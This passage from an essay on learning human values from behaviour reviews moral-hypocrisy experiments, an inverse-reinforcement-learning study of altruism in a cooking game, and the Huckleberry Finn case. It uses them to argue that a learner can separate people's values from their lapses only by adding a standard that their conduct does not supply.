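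Larger studies have found the same pattern, often in a weaker form. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran three online versions with 1,151 people in total, who had to decide who got a 5-minute arithmetic task and who got a 20-minute one. Defever (2016), in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, repeated the laboratory version with 161 students. Half of the people who flip a fair coin should lose, so if a share w of them took the better task, the estimated share of losers who ignored the result is 2w − 1.

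| Study | People who used the coin or randomizer | Share who then took the better task | Estimated share of losers who ignored the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batson | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| Dong and colleagues, first study | 101 | 68% | 37% |
| Dong and colleagues, second study | 236 | 88% | 76% |
| Dong and colleagues, third study | 242 | 69% | 39% |
| Defever | 81 | 70% | 41% |

The second online study used a computerized randomizer, while the other two asked people to find their own coin. In most of these samples, more than half of the losers seem to have accepted the result. The original figure of nine in ten came from a very small group and overstates how common cheating is.

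In *Moral masquerades*, Batson (2008) interprets the experiments as evidence of moral hypocrisy, the wish to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires, and reports finding little evidence of moral integrity. This corresponds to the Dana who is keen to seem honest. But some participants may have flipped the coin sincerely. Suppose fairness is worth 3 to someone and having the better task is worth 4. Before the flip, abiding by the coin means giving up a 50% chance of the better task, an average loss of 2, which is less than fairness is worth to them. If they lose the flip, abiding by it means giving up the full 4, which is more. Someone who then ignores the result may have given in to temptation, or may simply value fairness less than the better task.

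Participants' opinions of their own conduct are evidence against indifference. In Defever's study, about 72% said that the most moral approach was to flip the coin or give the other person the better task, yet 75% took the better task themselves. People who won the flip and took the better task rated their decision 7.7 on average on a nine-point scale of morality. Those who lost and took it anyway averaged 5.1, not far above the 4.3 of those who took it without flipping. Most losers who cheated therefore don't seem to have convinced themselves that they acted as fairly as the winners.

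When an analyst asks people to reflect on a lapse, they may state a principle they have just revised to excuse it. In a 1999 follow-up, *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson and colleagues labeled the sides of the coin so that nobody could misread the result, and people still cheated. The result was fair when participants sat in front of a mirror, which made them self-aware. However, when moral standards had not been on participants' minds beforehand, self-awareness led them to adjust their standards to fit their behavior.

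The mirror effect also failed to reappear. Defever used no mirror, one mirror or thirteen, and 68%, 73% and 70% of coin flippers, respectively, took the better task. The effect of moral reminders has not replicated either. In a well-known experiment, people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than people who had recalled books, apparently because they cheated less. In the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, which combined results from many laboratories, the Ten Commandments group claimed 0.11 more than the books group.

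### Paying to spare a stranger pain

Hypothetical questions avoid temptation, but the answers can be far from what people do. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each. On each of 20 trials, participants could spend up to £1 to weaken or stop an electric shock to a stranger. They received whatever they didn't spend, multiplied by a random number from 1 to 10. On average they kept £12.52 of the £20. Another 26 people, who only read a short description of the choice, said they would keep £1.53. Of 88 people asked to predict the result, 74% wrongly expected participants to keep less when the money and the shocks were real.

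The participants cared at least somewhat about the stranger even when it cost them money, since someone who didn't care at all would have spent nothing. They spent an average of £7.48, which would have brought them about £41 if they had kept it and every multiplier was equally likely.

The real stakes don't seem to explain the gap either. A further 15 people met the stranger, felt a sample shock and went through all 20 trials, knowing that the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much money as the people who thought both were real, though with groups this small, a moderate difference could have escaped notice. The detail of the situation apparently changed people's choices more than the real stakes did. An analyst might say that the short description let people consult their principles without distraction, or that it hid what they would have to give up to follow them. The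 experiment doesn't show which view is right, and the two views imply different values.

Blame offers another way to compare people's principles with their conduct. In *Neural and Cognitive Signatures of Guilt Predict Hypocritical Blame* (2022), participants chose whether to earn money by giving a stranger shocks, and later judged other people who had made the same choices. Those who blamed others for what they did themselves tended to feel more conflicted and to show more guilt-related brain activity. This suggests that they believed in the standards they applied to others but failed to meet them, which fits weakness of will.

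In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 61 of these participants a follow-up task in which they squeezed a handle to earn money for themselves or for another stranger. The more hypocritical blamers worked as hard as the others for themselves but less hard for the stranger. This difference was largest when helping was easy and the reward was high, which looks more like caring less about the stranger than like effort overpowering good intentions. If effort were the cause, the difference should have been largest when the work was hard. But few people did the hardest work for strangers, so there was little room for a difference there. The same people thus provide evidence for both weak will and weak concern, and they may well have some of each.

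### Learning generosity from a cooking game

These experiments compare what people do with what they say. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead used IRL to learn altruism from conduct alone. In a version of the cooking video game *Overcooked*, 190 Americans who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino each had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while a second cook, secretly a computer program, had to walk much farther. The participant could leave an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this took time away from making soup.

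In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup on average and White participants 0.14. The variation within each group was much larger than this difference, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. Oliveira and colleagues then extracted 2,958 short sequences, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down, and trained a separate reward function on each group's sequences with a form of maximum entropy IRL. If having the resource oneself is worth 1, the other cook having it was worth 0.27 in the function learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants.

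Without further training, the reward function learned from Latino participants also favored sharing more in all six new kitchen layouts. Another test used a different problem, in which a program with a regular income decides at each step whether to donate a unit of money to a poorer one. The features were matched by hand, so that "the other cook has an onion" became "the other agent has money." The program with the weight of 0.27 donated more often than the one with 0.08.

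This shows that a learned reward function can guide choices in a task that the people who supplied the data never saw, which copying their movements could not do. It doesn't show that those people would make the same choices, because none of them played the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues propose testing this. As a reason for caution, they note that Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

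The game is even weaker evidence of what either group thinks is right. A participant who shared nothing may have thought that competitors owe each other nothing, or may have meant to help but become absorbed in scoring points. The researchers did not measure beliefs or intentions, and this kind of IRL interprets a low rate of sharing as a sign that the participant places little value on sharing. The rate also changed easily. Participants who received onions from the program in the second round shared significantly more in the third, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the first. An analyst who had trained a model on data from the third round might have reported no cultural difference in altruism.

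The coin-flip studies show how far such a method could go wrong. A program that learned from how Defever's students assigned the tasks would have concluded that people value taking the better task, but only two of the 161 students said that simply taking it was the most moral choice.

### When a bias may be a value

With Dana, the analyst can at least appeal to a principle she states herself. Other common patterns in moral conduct are harder to classify, because many people who act in these ways would defend doing so.

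| Pattern | Read as a bias | Read as a value |
|---|---|---|
| *Partiality*: paying for one's own child's lessons when the money would do a stranger's child ten times as much good | Love distorts an equal concern for all children | Parents owe their own children more |
| *Scope neglect*: giving $50 to save 100 people and $55 to save 10,000 | The donor can't picture large numbers | The donor wants to contribute a fair share, which doesn't depend on the number |
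| *Omission preference*: refusing to cause a small harm that would prevent a larger one | Causing harm feels worse than it is | People are more responsible for what they do than for what they allow |

A father who pays for his child's lessons acts the same way whether he gives his child's welfare ten times the weight of a stranger's or gives both equal weight and chooses badly. Asking him may show which description he accepts. If he still thinks, after careful reflection, that he owes his child more, partiality is one of his values. A critic who believes that morality requires impartiality will say he is wrong. No further fact about his conduct will settle that disagreement, so a designer who programs a learner to correct his partiality is taking the critic's side.

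Psychological studies often find patterns of moral judgment that could reflect either values or biases. In *Reinforcement learning of altruistic punishment differs between cultures and across the lifespan*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese adults, unlike Americans, were slower to learn to punish unfair members of their own group than unfair outsiders. They describe this as a possible tendency toward favoritism that may also reinforce collectivist values. Ziano, Wang and colleagues confirmed in samples of 46 and 314 people that most judge harm more leniently when it is a by-product of an action than when the action causes it directly. Replication makes it more certain that people draw this distinction, but it doesn't show whether the distinction is a moral insight or an error people make consistently.

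What people say they would do can also differ from what they do when the choice is between acting and doing nothing. A press release from the Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which people could press a button to divert a shock from a group of mice to a single mouse. People who only imagined the choice were twice as likely to do nothing as people who thought they faced real mice. Whether the people in the laboratory gave in to pressure or were helped by the real situation to overcome a bias depends on whether reluctance to cause harm is a value or a bias.

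Observers tend to use their own morals to decide what a person who acts against their beliefs really values, often without noticing. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, had 54 students read one of two versions of a story about Jim, whose feelings sometimes lead him to act against his beliefs. Students rated claims about his values on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). When Jim believed in discrimination but felt drawn toward racial equality, they averaged 4.4 for the claim that he really values equality. When he believed in equality but felt drawn toward discrimination, they averaged 6.6 for the claim that he really values discrimination. They rated the strength of his beliefs and feelings about the same in both versions.

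Judgments of weakness of will follow the same pattern. In a story by Sousa and Mauro, an assassin either decides to quit and kills for money anyway, or decides to kill and can't go through with it because it feels wrong. He breaks his resolution in both versions. But when Newman and colleagues used this story and a similar one about a robber, participants saw much more weakness of will when the man did the wrong thing. Sousa and Mauro suggest that some people assume everyone knows deep down that acting morally is best.

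A program that learned from such judgments, as Armstrong suggests, would pick up the judges' morals along with their understanding of psychology. People who prize honesty would tend to teach it that Dana is weak-willed. Judges with different morals would teach it different things. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025), a study of 803 Americans, confirmed that liberals are more likely than conservatives to see a change toward liberal views as revealing someone's true self, and that the reverse holds for changes toward conservative views.

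### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck grew up among slave owners and believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when two men come looking for runaways, he lies to protect him. Afterward he feels he has done wrong, though he thinks he would feel just as bad if he had given Jim up.

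Huck shows all the signs that would have marked Dana as weak-willed. He states a principle, resolves in advance to follow it, breaks the resolution under pressure and feels guilty. An assistant that treated his principle as his real value and his sympathy as a temptation would help him keep his resolution, perhaps by keeping Jim out of his sight until the men arrived. Huck would then act on his own judgment, and Jim would be returned to slavery as a result.

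*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) uses Huck's story to show how sympathy can conflict with a bad morality. It contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who acknowledged that mass murder was hard on the men who carried it out and praised them for not giving in to such feelings. Strength of will made Himmler's conduct worse. Live Science's *Oddly, Hypocrisy Rooted in High Morals* describes a survey of students that found something similar on a much smaller scale. The students who cheated least and those who cheated most both considered being moral an important part of who they were, but the first group thought cheating was wrong and the second thought it was sometimes justified.

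An analyst can't solve the problem by always siding with sympathy. Bennett thought that sympathy can conflict with good moralities too, as when a mother has to hand a frightened, sick child to a doctor. According to *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), he also held that people act irrationally when they follow sympathy against their morality, even if the result is good.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. She thinks he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, which is a good moral reason to help him, even though Huck doesn't recognize it as one. James Montmarquet objected that Huck deserves no praise, because Huck lacks the belief that he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck against this objection. If Arpaly is right, protecting Jim expresses what Huck values, and the principle he states is mistaken. If Bennett is right, Huck's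 feelings overrode his judgment. Both accounts fit what Huck does, and an assistant would have to choose between them before it could help him do better.

### Where the standard comes from

To behave better than the people it learns from, a program has to rank something they didn't do above what they did. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that their conduct alone can't justify that ranking. A model of their errors can, but only by adding a standard that doesn't come from their conduct. For the students with the coin, that standard might be that people's words are a better guide to their values than their deeds. The same standard gives the wrong answer for Huck, and we know this only because we already think slavery is wrong.

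One reply is that this needn't worry us much, because people share enough moral standards to fill in what the conduct leaves out. Bennett admits that he can't prove his morality better than the ones he calls bad, but he expects his readers to agree that they are bad, "and that is all I need." The designers of a learning program could likewise specify that slavery is wrong without first proving it. Oliveira and colleagues suggest something similar when they warn that their method could learn a group's prejudices and propose filters to block discriminatory behavior. The filters would apply a standard that people hold but that the program didn't learn from the behavior it observed.

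This reply seems right about cases such as Dana's. Nearly everyone thinks she should have told her friend the truth, or at least warned him to find another reader, and a program could rely on that agreement without knowing which explanation of her lie is correct. But Huck's neighbors also agreed with one another, and a program that took its standards from them would have classed his decency as a lapse.

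People also share standards for criticizing a consensus, such as checking the facts and listening to the people a practice harms. Huck's neighbors never listened to Jim, but a program that applied these standards could have criticized the town's morality using ideas the townspeople accepted in other matters. But it would have had to treat Jim as someone whose objections deserved an answer, and the town was wrong about exactly that. People who have listened to everyone concerned still disagree about partiality, so a program takes a side whether it corrects the father's choice or leaves it alone.
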